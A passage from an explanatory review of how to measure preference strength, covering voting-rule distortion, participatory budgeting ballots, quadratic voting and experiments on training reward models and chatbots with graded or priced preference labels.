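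Other signs of strength did better. When the researchers treated pairs on which the four workers agreed as stronger preferences, the reward model's score on a separate test rose by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement is another form of choice frequency, pooled over four people, and it requires four answers per pair. It may have helped by identifying pairs where one answer was obviously wrong, even if no one felt strongly about the difference.

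### What else makes people slow?

Reading can take much longer than deciding, as it did in Hui and Berberich's experiment with web documents. In the phone contract experiment, students spent an average of 15.5 of the 28.6 seconds looking at the contracts' features. If the town describes one project in three lines and another in three paragraphs, the total time will mostly reflect the length of the text. Timing the reading separately, as Hui and Berberich did, avoids this problem.

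Response time can also depend on the movements needed to answer. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several options from a menu if they liked them equally. They answered faster when they selected only one, perhaps because they had a clear favourite or just because they had fewer boxes to tick.

Differences in speed between people can be larger than any effect of preference strength. When Jiang and colleagues grouped their students by response time, the slowest group took 76 seconds longer on average than the fastest for one pair of contracts. Comparing each person's response times only with their own removes constant differences between people, but people also change during a session. Practice makes them faster, and fatigue may make them slower or careless. In the experiment with lines, people took longer over wrong choices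 than right ones, but this difference shrank as the session went on. As with scores, asking the questions in random order keeps such changes from looking like differences between the projects.

Higher stakes can also slow people down. Duffy and Smith's participants took longer to choose between the same two lines when the difference between them was worth twice as much money. Anyone who treated slow answers as a sign of weak preferences would have concluded that participants cared less when more money was at stake.

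## What does a group decision lose when it knows only rankings?

A group that knows only which options people prefer can choose one with far less total utility than another. Suppose 100 residents vote on whether to spend the town's money on the playground or the library roof:

| | Utility from playground | Utility from roof |
|---|---|---|
| 51 residents who slightly prefer the playground | 51 × 0.51 = 26 | 51 × 0.49 = 25 |
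| 49 residents who strongly prefer the roof | 49 × 0 = 0 | 49 × 1 = 49 |
| Total | 26 | 74 |

The playground wins by two votes, although the roof would provide almost three times as much total utility. The ballots would look the same if the 49 library users hardly cared. Companies that train AI systems on plain choices also lose information about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

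With two options, the majority's choice has the lower total when

average strength in the minority / average strength in the majority > majority votes / minority votes

In a 51–49 vote, the minority's preferences outweigh the majority's in total if its members care just over 4% more on average. In an 80–20 vote, they would have to care more than four times as much. The library users care 50 times as much, since their gap is 1 and the majority's is 0.02.

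### How bad can it get?

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, defined a measure of this loss. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

highest total utility of any option / total utility of the winner

across all ballots and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick the best option.

Calculating the ratio involves adding up different people's utilities, which requires an assumption about how they compare. Many of the bounds assume that each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Without such an assumption, the ratio has no upper limit, because one resident might value the roof a million times as much as anyone else values anything.

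With 51 votes for the playground, the ratio is highest if its supporters value both projects at 0.5 and the other residents don't value the playground at all. The roof's total is then 74.5 and the playground's 25.5, a ratio of 2.9. If the town picked the roof instead, the ratio could reach 3.1, because the roof's supporters might value both projects at 0.5 while the playground's supporters don't value the roof at all. So the majority's choice is slightly safer when the town knows only the votes. A project that wins 80% of the vote has at least two-thirds of the best possible total.

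Distortion gets worse as the list of options grows. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument that limits the distortion of plurality, the rule that picks the option with the most first choices. With ten projects, the winner must be the favourite of at least a tenth of residents. Each of them values it at 0.1 or more, because a resident's favourite can't be worth less than the average of the ten. Its total value is therefore at least 1% of the number of residents. No project's total can exceed the number of residents, so the distortion is at most 100, or m² for m options.

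No rule that avoids chance can do much better than this. Suppose eight of the ten projects are each the favourite of ten of the 80 residents. Half of each favourite's supporters put project X second, and the other half put project Y second. If the rule picks one of the eight favourites, its ten supporters may value all ten projects equally, which gives it a total of 1. Everyone else who put X second may value X as much as their favourite, which gives X a total of 18.5. Picking X or Y could be even worse, because residents may place no value on their second choice.

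Choosing a project at random has a better guarantee than plurality. The projects' totals average one-tenth of the number of residents, so a random draw has a distortion of at most 10. Rules that combine chance with rankings can reduce the distortion to roughly the square root of the number of projects. Few towns would want to choose at random, despite the better guarantee. Distortion measures only the worst case, and a rule with a poor guarantee may still do well in most elections.

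The bounds are much lower if utility depends on distance. Suppose two sites for the playground are a mile apart. Fifty residents live halfway between them and vote for site A, while 50 live next to site B and vote for B. Residents would walk 75 miles in total to reach site A but only 25 to reach site B, so a rule that breaks the tie in favour of A makes them walk three times as far as necessary. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best rule that doesn't use chance never exceeds this ratio of 3, however many sites there are. This assumes that a mile is equally bad for everyone. For rules that use chance, *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) gives a bound of 2.5.

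### Adding a few questions about strength

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies voting rules that use everyone's ranking plus each person's answers to a few cardinal questions. A value question asks what one option is worth to the person. A comparison question asks whether one option is worth at least, say, twice as much as another.

In the simplest method, everyone puts a value on their favourite option, and the option with the highest total wins. In the vote above, the playground would get 51 × 0.51 ≈ 26 and the roof 49 × 1 = 49, so one question per resident is enough to reverse the result. With m options, the winner gets at least 1/m of the total reported value. Nobody values any option more than their favourite, so no option can be worth more than m times as much to the whole group as the winner.

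Asking about each person's top few options improves the guarantee:

| Value questions per person | Highest possible ratio, m options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m² | 100 |
| 1 | m | 10 |
| 2 | 1 + (m − 1)/2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1 + (m − 1)/5 | 2.8 |
| About log m | Grows like √m | – |
| About (log m)² | A constant | – |

The method in the last two rows starts with the value each person gives their favourite option. It then searches their ranking for the last option that passes a cut-off, such as being worth at least half as much as the favourite. Each question the person answers halves the part of the list left to search, as in sorting. The method then treats every option above the cut-off as worth the same as the last one that passed. More searches with different cut-offs give more precise estimates.

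These searches save effort only on long lists. Ignoring constant factors, (log₂ m)² is about 100 questions for a thousand options but 11 for ten, more than the ten questions it takes to score every option. A town with ten projects can still use the finding that the first few questions help most.

The answers don't have to be exact. Amanatidis and colleagues show that the guarantees keep the same form if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, though the ratios get larger. The researchers described earlier, who compared the value of academic works, were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That would be tolerable here, but an occasional answer a thousand times too high would not be. The results for value questions also don't require utilities to add up to 1, but they use everyone's numbers as reported.

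People could instead mark the large gaps in their rankings. *Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) shows that ignoring such marks can lose a lot of utility. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies them in the model with distances. If the marks are voluntary, the guarantee stays at 3, because people might not use them. If everyone must write "much better" whenever an option is at most half as far away as the next one on their list, then by the paper's formula a rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee less than 2 with two options or about 2.9 with ten. Marks help more when people place the first one near the top of their ranking. Even these gains assume that "much better" means the same to everyone, and the people who judged web pages differed widely in what they meant by "definitely better".

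### Ballots for town budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Cities have used several kinds of ballot for this, and researchers have proposed others:

- **Approval:** choose up to a fixed number of projects, often four or five
- **Threshold approval:** choose every project worth at least a certain number of points
- **Knapsack:** choose a set of projects that fits the budget
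- **Ranking:** order the projects by value, or by value for money
- **Points:** divide 100 points between the projects

In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues compared the distortion of all these ballots except points and ordinary approval. With rules that use chance, distortion grows like m for knapsack ballots, which is no better than choosing at random. It grows roughly like √m for rankings and log m for threshold approval. But in simulations based on two Boston elections, the best rules without chance lost only 2–3% of the attainable utility. The researchers drew random utilities consistent with the real ballots, so the simulations would seldom have included an indifferent majority facing a passionate minority.

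In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues then tested the ballots on more than 1,200 crowd workers, who imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose from ten items, such as water and a compass. To measure how good an outcome was, the researchers used 60 people's ballots to pick a set of items, then counted the points 60 other people had given that set.

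| Ballot | Average time to vote | Ballots that fit the same person's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (up to five) | 45 s | More than half | Under 0.5% |
| Knapsack | About 70 s | More than a third | Between 0.5% and 8% |
| Ranking by value | About 70 s | Few | 8% |
| Ranking by value for money | Almost 3 minutes | Few | Under 0.5% |
| Points | 96 s | – | – |

Giving points took about twice as long as approving five items and brought little benefit in this test, because the approval ballots already led to almost the best possible set. But the island was an easy case, because the five most popular items received 78% of the points and cost less than half the budget, so a ballot only had to identify items nearly everyone wanted.

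The poor results for rankings are partly due to how the researchers analysed them. A ranking shows a person's top five items, so the town could count it as an approval ballot and get the same outcome as approval, if people are equally accurate in both formats. The 8% loss therefore probably comes from the counting rule, which guarded against the worst case. The consistency test was also harder for rankings. If someone has a 90% chance of ordering each of the nine neighbouring pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, they would get the whole ranking right only 39% of the time.

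Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, used more realistic elections, with 10 or 20 real projects and a map of an imaginary city. About 1,800 people each voted in one of four elections, using one of the six formats. Approval was again the quickest and value-for-money ranking the slowest, with points and threshold approval in between. People rated points as quite easy to use, even though voting with points took longer than approval.

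After voting, everyone answered questions about the task and their own ballot. People who had ranked the projects did best and those who had given points did worst. The questions tested memory and attention, so this doesn't contradict the island experiment, where rankings rarely matched people's points. But the two studies' results differed on how well people felt they could express themselves, with approval coming last on the island and first in the city.

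The counting rule affected the outcome more than the ballot format did. When Fairstein and colleagues funded the most popular projects until the money ran out, different formats often led to different projects. They also tried the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget on paper and funds a project only if its supporters' combined shares cover its cost. This method funded almost the same projects for every format. Their comparison of total utility is weaker evidence, because each person used only one format and the researchers had to guess utilities from the ballots.

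Real elections suggest that adding comparisons to a ballot can take voters little extra time. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that in Boston in 2015, the median voter took 61 seconds to approve four of ten projects, 70 seconds to fill in a knapsack ballot and 14 seconds, or 3.5 seconds per comparison, to compare four pairs by value for money. The crowd workers on the island needed almost three minutes to rank everything by the same standard. However, the Boston voters had already read about the projects, and they compared only four of the 45 possible pairs. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), a study of 121 ballots, found that voters spent longer on knapsack ballots than on approval ballots and were slightly more likely to give up.

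### Paying for votes with points

In quadratic voting, people show how much they care about each issue by spending a budget on votes. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, gave Americans 100 credits each to buy votes for or against ten policies. One vote on a policy cost one credit, two cost four, three cost nine, and so on.

The rising price encourages people to spread their votes. If each vote cost one credit, someone who wanted the most influence would spend every credit on the issue they cared about most. With quadratic prices, the cost of one more vote rises in step with the number already bought, so it makes sense to buy votes in proportion to preference strength. Someone who cares twice as much about the minimum wage as about gun control, and not at all about the rest, could buy nine votes on the minimum wage and four on gun control for 97 credits.

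Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned other people to say how strongly they supported or opposed each policy, either with or without a question about how important the issue was to them. Everyone then had chances to act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group campaigning for gun control. The ordinary questions predicted these actions reasonably well. Adding the importance question improved the predictions somewhat. Quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement, and it helped separate people who would all have chosen the strongest answer on an ordinary scale.

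An experiment by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) also found that quadratic surveys matched people's donations better than ordinary scales did. Medium and large budgets of credits worked better than small ones. The lab points out that the experiment doesn't show whether the quadratic prices matter, since any limited budget makes people weigh issues against each other.

Predicting donations is a better test than repeating a question, because donors give up something real. But donations also depend on income and on how useful someone thinks a donation is, so they don't measure preference strength alone.

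The drawback is the effort of considering all the issues together, keeping track of credits and going back to change earlier answers. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that some people may fall back on shortcuts, and that having too few credits may force people to take votes away from issues at random. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, see this mental load as an obstacle to wider use and designed a version in which people organise the options before they vote. The nearest format with a published time here is ordinary points, which took twice as long as approval in the desert island task. A town would therefore need a reason to think that preferences differ a lot in strength before it asked everyone how strong theirs were.

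### Should strength count?

If the town adds up scores, residents can exaggerate. The 51 who slightly prefer the playground can score it at 1 and the roof at 0. If they all do so, the playground wins by 51 to 49, as it would in a majority vote, and the effort of collecting scores is wasted. Here, 49 of the 51 would have to exaggerate to change the result. In a closer contest a few would be enough, and the honest residents would lose influence to them.

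The town gains little by asking how strong people's preferences are if it insists on a rule under which nobody can expect to gain by lying. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) describes a randomized rule that meets this requirement and uses only rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, when everyone's utilities have the same sum, the best rules that meet the requirement are essentially all of this kind.

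Supporters of quadratic voting reply that a budget discourages exaggeration, because extra votes on one issue leave fewer for the others. This is a good reply when people vote on many issues, though someone who is sure that the roof will win can still save their credits for something else. People also have little to gain by exaggerating in an anonymous survey that decides nothing.

Another objection is that nobody can compare one person's preference strength with another's. Residents use scales differently, and a total of 74 means nothing if one person's 0.5 is another's 0.1. Quadratic voting has the same problem, because someone who cares deeply about all ten policies can cast only about three votes on each, the same as someone who cares mildly about them all.

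Rough comparisons may still be enough when the difference is large. For the playground to have the higher total, the scores would have to understate its supporters' utilities, relative to everyone else's, by a factor of more than 48. A town could doubt that even if it were quite unsure how to compare residents. In a closer case, such as 45 against 55, the errors that miscalibration often causes could reverse the result.

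One way to avoid the comparison is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. If a resident doubles all their numbers, every option's product doubles and the order stays the same. In the example, the roof still wins, because the playground's product contains 49 zeros. But a single zero is enough to make a product zero, so anyone who says that an option is worthless to them has great power.

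Some people object to counting strength even if the town could measure it perfectly. They think each resident is entitled to an equal say, so 51 people who want a playground should not lose to 49 because the 49 feel more strongly. Strong feelings may also reflect temperament more than need. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2023) treat majority rule and counting strength as two principles that can conflict, and calculate how much each voting rule can be expected to sacrifice. By this measure, plurality does better than majority rule, and majority rule does better than the Borda rule, which gives options points for their place in each ranking. So a rule that uses more of each person's ranking does not necessarily balance the two principles better.

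RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* answers that everyone gets the same amount of voice and can choose where to use it. Benadè and colleagues similarly describe equal budgets of points as a form of one person, one vote. Residents who care little about the roof can spend fewer points on it and have more influence over something else, such as bus routes. This works only if the town votes on several questions together. If the only question were whether to choose the playground or the roof, every resident who wanted to win would spend the whole budget on it, and the playground would again win by 51 to 49.

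## Do AI models trained on stated preference strength do better?

In most published tests, AI models trained on stated preference strength have done slightly better than models trained on plain choices. Few of these tests can show that the strength labels caused the improvement.

To teach a chatbot which answers people like, developers show annotators a prompt (the text a user typed) with two answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers and usually gives chosen ones higher scores, called rewards, than rejected ones. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards.

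Christiano and colleagues introduced this approach in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). According to Whitfill and Slocum, developers have avoided asking people how strongly they prefer one option because they worried about noise, miscalibration and mental effort.

### How a strength label changes training

Training reduces a loss, a number that is higher when the rewards fit the labels worse. For a plain choice, the loss is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. Here σ(gap) = 1/(1 + e^−gap) is the probability of the annotator's choice under the Bradley-Terry model.

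Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways to use a strength label m in training, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One subtracts m, as a margin, from the gap between the two responses' scores, and the other multiplies the loss by m. A developer can also use regression, which trains the model to make the gap equal m.

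Suppose the gap is currently 1. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes it to grow, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap widens:

| Method | Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | −ln σ(gap) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | −ln σ(gap − m) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | −m × ln σ(gap) | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Regression | (gap − m)² | 0 | 4 |

Regression stops widening the gap between two answers' scores when it matches the label, and narrows the gap if it grows too large. The other methods always widen the gap, though more and more weakly. Scaling has the same effect as counting a "much better" answer as three plain choices, so it helps only if people's grades follow the real gaps between answers.

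Someone also has to decide how much bigger "much better" is than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids this by estimating the thresholds between grades from the data. Its models predicted about 85% of new strength labels to within one grade. For comparison, always guessing a tie would be within one grade for about 55% of the pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

### Results with graded labels

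Meta used margins based on people's graded labels when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) summarises Meta's finding that margins could make the reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially when the two answers clearly differed.

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then made a graded comparison of the same two answers. The researchers trained reward models on about 6,800 of these pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should give the better answer a higher reward.

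| Training data and method | RewardBench result |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, regression | 93.0 |

Strength labels helped only when they scaled the loss, and even then not in every category. On reasoning tasks, the plain loss did better, 97.9 against 96.0. Scores worked about as well as the best use of graded comparisons. A model trained first on scores and then on scaled comparisons did better than either alone, reaching 93.7.

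The differences almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward by how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it than before training. On Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9.

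Noise may be one reason for the small gains. Annotators' agreement on which option was better and by how much was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers and pairs without a clear winner, but removing answers that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining answers are right.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Reward models trained on parts of it with the scaled loss beat the best earlier results on two tests by about ten percentage points. The main results don't include a model trained without the strength labels, so the improvement could come entirely from better prompts, answers and annotators.

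The grades also varied with the company that collected them. One company's annotators most often called an answer "better", while another's, who judged answers in languages other than English, gave more hedged labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts may have differed in difficulty.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether the strength labels in these data help. They trained two sizes of chatbot with plain DPO and with margins, then used a separate reward model to judge the answers to 800 new prompts. The smaller chatbot with margins beat its plain counterpart 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The larger one with margins won 54.8% of the time, plus or minus about 3.4 points.

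The paper's most elaborate method won 65.3% of the time with the larger chatbot, but it also adjusts for the length of the answers and for how uncertain each prompt seems to be. Without the adjustment for uncertainty, it won 56.6%. SimPO, an existing method that corrects for length and ignores people's strength labels, won 58.9%. Most of the improvement therefore can't be credited to the labels.

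Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the labels carry information. They left out one annotator's answer at a time and tested whether that annotator was more likely to agree with the others when the others gave stronger labels. When the others agreed on a winner with an average strength above 1.5, the remaining annotator agreed 100% of the time, compared with 96% when the average was lower.

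The way the data were cleaned guarantees a result of 100%, even if annotators had chosen their grades at random, so the result is not evidence for the labels. The published data keep three answers per pair and exclude any pair whose answers differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. If the other two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one of them answered 2 or 3. The third answer must be within two points of that, so it is at least 0, and since the scale has no 0, it must favour the same side.

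Two other results also suggest small or uncertain gains. Kaufmann and colleagues' method gained little from annotators' own strength labels, and they note that most annotators' labels were too uneven to form many useful rankings. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* reports that reward models trained on five grades did better than those trained on three, which did better than those trained on two, but it used simulated labels in which the grades were informative by design.

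### Why plain choices may not be enough

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers have been collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no training method using only plain choices, however many, can always select the model a developer likes best.

Their argument needs only two candidate models. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in an answer about medicine, while model B improves the style of two other answers. Now imagine two developers who agree about which answer to each prompt is better:

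| | Value of the medical correction | Value of each style improvement | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 100 | 0.2 | A (100 against 0.4) |
| Second developer | 1 | 1 | B (2 against 1) |

Their choices are identical, with one win for A and two for B. A training method that uses only these choices must select the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

The problem arises only if the developer can't make all three improvements at once. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons rose. Some of those comparisons could have had wrong labels, in which case moving away from them was correct.

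According to a second theorem, amounts solve the problem if a developer has accurate ones for every possible pair of answers to every prompt. Regression on those amounts then leads to the best available model. Real data are far from complete and contain errors, so the theorem shows only what amounts could achieve in principle.

### What the first theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that a choice shows only which answer is better, not by how much. In a random-utility model, choices also depend on preference strength, because people make more mistakes when the gap is small. With Bradley-Terry errors, the first developer would almost always pick the corrected medical answer, while the second would pick it only 73% of the time, so repeated choices would distinguish the two developers.

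Whitfill and Slocum rightly reply that real data usually contain only one choice per pair, and that people would avoid an obvious spelling mistake almost as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

Another of their objections is weaker. They say that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths, and that the amounts people named follow a more peaked one. But the model's logistic curve describes the random error within one comparison, not how the true gaps vary from prompt to prompt, so the shape of the pooled amounts can't refute the model.

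The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask which of two improvements matters more. The answer requires no numbers and would distinguish the two developers in the example. Chittepu and colleagues built a training method on this idea. If the improvement from D to C is smaller than that from B to A, the method uses the smaller gap as a margin for the larger one.

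In the main experiment, AI-generated scores determined which preference was stronger. A reward model judged answers from the chatbot trained with the new method better than a plain DPO chatbot's 62.4% of the time. Using the exact score differences as margins gave 61.3%, and using them to scale the loss gave 53.7%. In a smaller experiment, where GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, the new method won 62.2% of the time, against 56.9% for margins. People supplied no labels in either experiment, so it remains unclear how reliably they could judge which of two preferences is stronger.

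Knowing the order of the gaps isn't always enough, either. An improvement worth 5 outweighs two worth 2 each but not two worth 3 each, although it is the largest single improvement in both cases.

### Putting a price on better answers

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The labelers picked the better answer in each pair and said how much they would pay for it.

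Some of the values look sensible. Replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures got 6.34, while replacing one acceptable definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one got 0.13. But labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them judged, and each training example had just one labeler.

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much. The researchers divide each labeler's amounts by their spread, which corrects for labelers who overstate every amount by the same factor. It doesn't correct for labelers who exaggerate the value of only some kinds of improvement, for example by claiming that they would pay a lot for safety because it sounds responsible. For some labels in the dataset, labelers didn't use money and instead compared each improvement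 with a reference improvement worth 1.

The 6–10% extra time is the labelers' own estimate rather than a measurement. It doesn't need to be exact, because if amounts are no noisier than choices, they carry enough extra information about close pairs to justify far more extra time. The noise in the amounts is the bigger uncertainty, and the study didn't ask labelers the same question twice to measure it.

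### The 56% lower error

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the choices with DPO and another on the amounts with regression, a method they call CDPO. They then compared the gaps each model implied with amounts held out of training. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower. They conclude that the amounts contain information about strength that choices lack.

The test favours CDPO, because regression trains a model to minimise this error and DPO doesn't. CDPO could have a much lower error even if the labels were useless. Suppose the gaps from DPO are typically as large as the stated amounts but unrelated to them. A model that gave every pair of answers a gap of zero would then have a 50% lower error than DPO, without having learned anything about strength. A better test would rescale both models' gaps to fit the amounts as well as possible, or check how well each model ranks the improvements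 by size.

### Did the chatbots improve?

The most convincing of their three experiments used two models that differed on only three prompts, which made them simple enough for people to judge as a whole. Labelers gave choices and amounts for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO selected a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

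The methods selected different models in only 48 cases, so using the amounts changed the result 12% of the time. In 12 of these cases the labeler liked the models equally, so both methods were right. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times. Including the ties, CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times.

This is a large difference on the problem the theorem describes, but it may be overstated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results. Labelers may also have chosen the overall winner to match amounts they had already given.

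The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO received the exact difference in reward between two answers, while DPO received only which answer had the higher reward. The chatbot trained with CDPO earned 50% more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO chatbot did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them as plain comparisons. The results support a ratio of about a seventh, and only when the amounts contain no noise.

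The third experiment trained chatbots on the amounts from the five labelers:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive improvements only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Style improvements only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

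CDPO did better on improvements that people or the AI considered important, and worse on style, as one would hope. But both models were close to 50% overall, the score expected from guessing. The results also depended a lot on a training setting that controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. With a lower value, CDPO got 65% right and DPO 50%, but with a higher value both got 34%. That is much worse than guessing and suggests that something was wrong with the training or the test.

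Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins. On 500 prompts, that is about ten extra wins, which could be due to chance. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two chatbots scored within half a point of each other.

CDPO also differs from DPO in both its labels and its loss. A developer could separate the two effects by running the same regression with every amount replaced by a fixed number. That would be close to IPO, an existing method that, as Chittepu and colleagues explain, uses regression to train every gap towards the same size. If CDPO still did better, the difference would be due to the amounts.

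### When scores and comparisons disagree

Developers can also calculate preference strength by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, but scores and comparisons of the same answers may conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of chatbot answers. One group scored each answer from 1 to 7, and another picked the better answer or called the pair equal. After the researchers combined three people's judgements in each format, the scores and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of the pairs.

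Most of the disagreement involved ties:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14% |

Some disagreement is inevitable because different people gave the scores and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others who had compared the same pair. Agreement was 62.7%, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. The same rule gives 63% agreement between the formats in the table, so scores and comparisons conflicted about as much as people did when they answered the same question. The format may still have had some effect, since judgements combined from three people should agree more often than a single person's.

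The evaluation format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with an older model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11 points and the score-trained one by 5. When people scored the answers instead, the two were nearly tied, with gains of 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

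Conflicts were much rarer when the same annotators used both formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded comparison. These annotators saw both answers and scored them just before comparing them, so they could easily keep their judgements consistent. They still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, so a five-step scale can miss many preferences.

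Newer work confirms that scores and comparisons conflict for AI judges, but not yet for people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between the two formats in every AI model it tested. The study's human annotators also gave inconsistent and circular answers, especially on harder material, but this shows noise within their judgements rather than a conflict between formats. To measure how much the format matters for people, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same answers twice in each format, with enough time in between to forget, and check whether their judgements differ more between formats than within each one.

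## How should a system spend a fixed budget of questions?

Anyone designing a survey has to choose its questions before knowing how noisy or slow the answers will be. A small pilot can supply most of the missing information:

1. Decide whether the decision requires an order or amounts.
2. Ask a few people both kinds of question about a few options, and ask everything twice.
3. Estimate the noise in each format and the time per answer.
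4. Choose the format that gives more information per minute, or mix the two.

A ranking is enough if the town only wants to know which project most residents put first. The town also needs to know how strongly residents prefer each project if one expensive project competes with several cheap ones, or if a minority may care much more than the majority.

For the pilot, five residents could score six projects twice and compare all 15 pairs twice, with other questions in between. If the difference between a resident's two scores for the same project has a standard deviation of 14 points, the noise in one score is about 10 points (14/√2). To put comparisons on the same scale, the town can look at pairs whose average scores are about 10 points apart. If residents pick the higher-scored project 80% of the time, Thurstone's curve puts the noise in a comparison at about 12 points (10/0.84). This is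 a slight overestimate, because the average scores contain errors too.

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, avoid that problem by fitting scores and comparisons together. They assume that scores are a linear function of the utilities behind the comparisons, and estimate the line, the utilities and a noise ratio c. The ratio is the noise of one score divided by the noise that each option contributes to a comparison. A comparison contains one such error from each of its two options, so the town's pilot gives c = 10/(12/√2), or about 1.18.

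Their estimates of c vary a lot between tasks:

| Task | c |
|---|---|
| Piano notes | 1.74 |
| Compressed videos | 1.5 |
| Distorted photographs (TID2013 collection) | 1.24 |
| Distances between cities | 0.91 |
| Misspellings | 0.81 |
| Distorted photographs (LIVE collection) | 0.8 |
| Ages | 0.76 |

Two collections of distorted photographs gave opposite results, so a town shouldn't rely on someone else's figure. The piano, distance, misspelling and age data come from the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues. In three of these four tasks c is below 1, so a comparison had more than √2 times the noise of a score, the reverse of what the 2016 paper concluded. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues caution that c in these tasks also reflects how many answers each format received. They also found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the distance scores and the true distances when they used the whole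 dataset, so the scores were informative even though they did poorly in the test with five workers.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend comparisons if c is above 1 and scores if it is below 1. The break-even rule for near ties gives a more exact threshold of 1.25 for a long list when comparisons and scores take equal time. In the TID2013 experiment, a comparison took 3.4 seconds and a score took 7.7, which lowers the threshold to about 0.83. For these photographs c was 1.24, just below the equal-time threshold, so comparisons were better only because they were faster.

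A pilot of this size measures the noise of scores only to within about 13%, so it can miss a small difference between the formats. But close to the threshold, choosing the wrong format does little harm.

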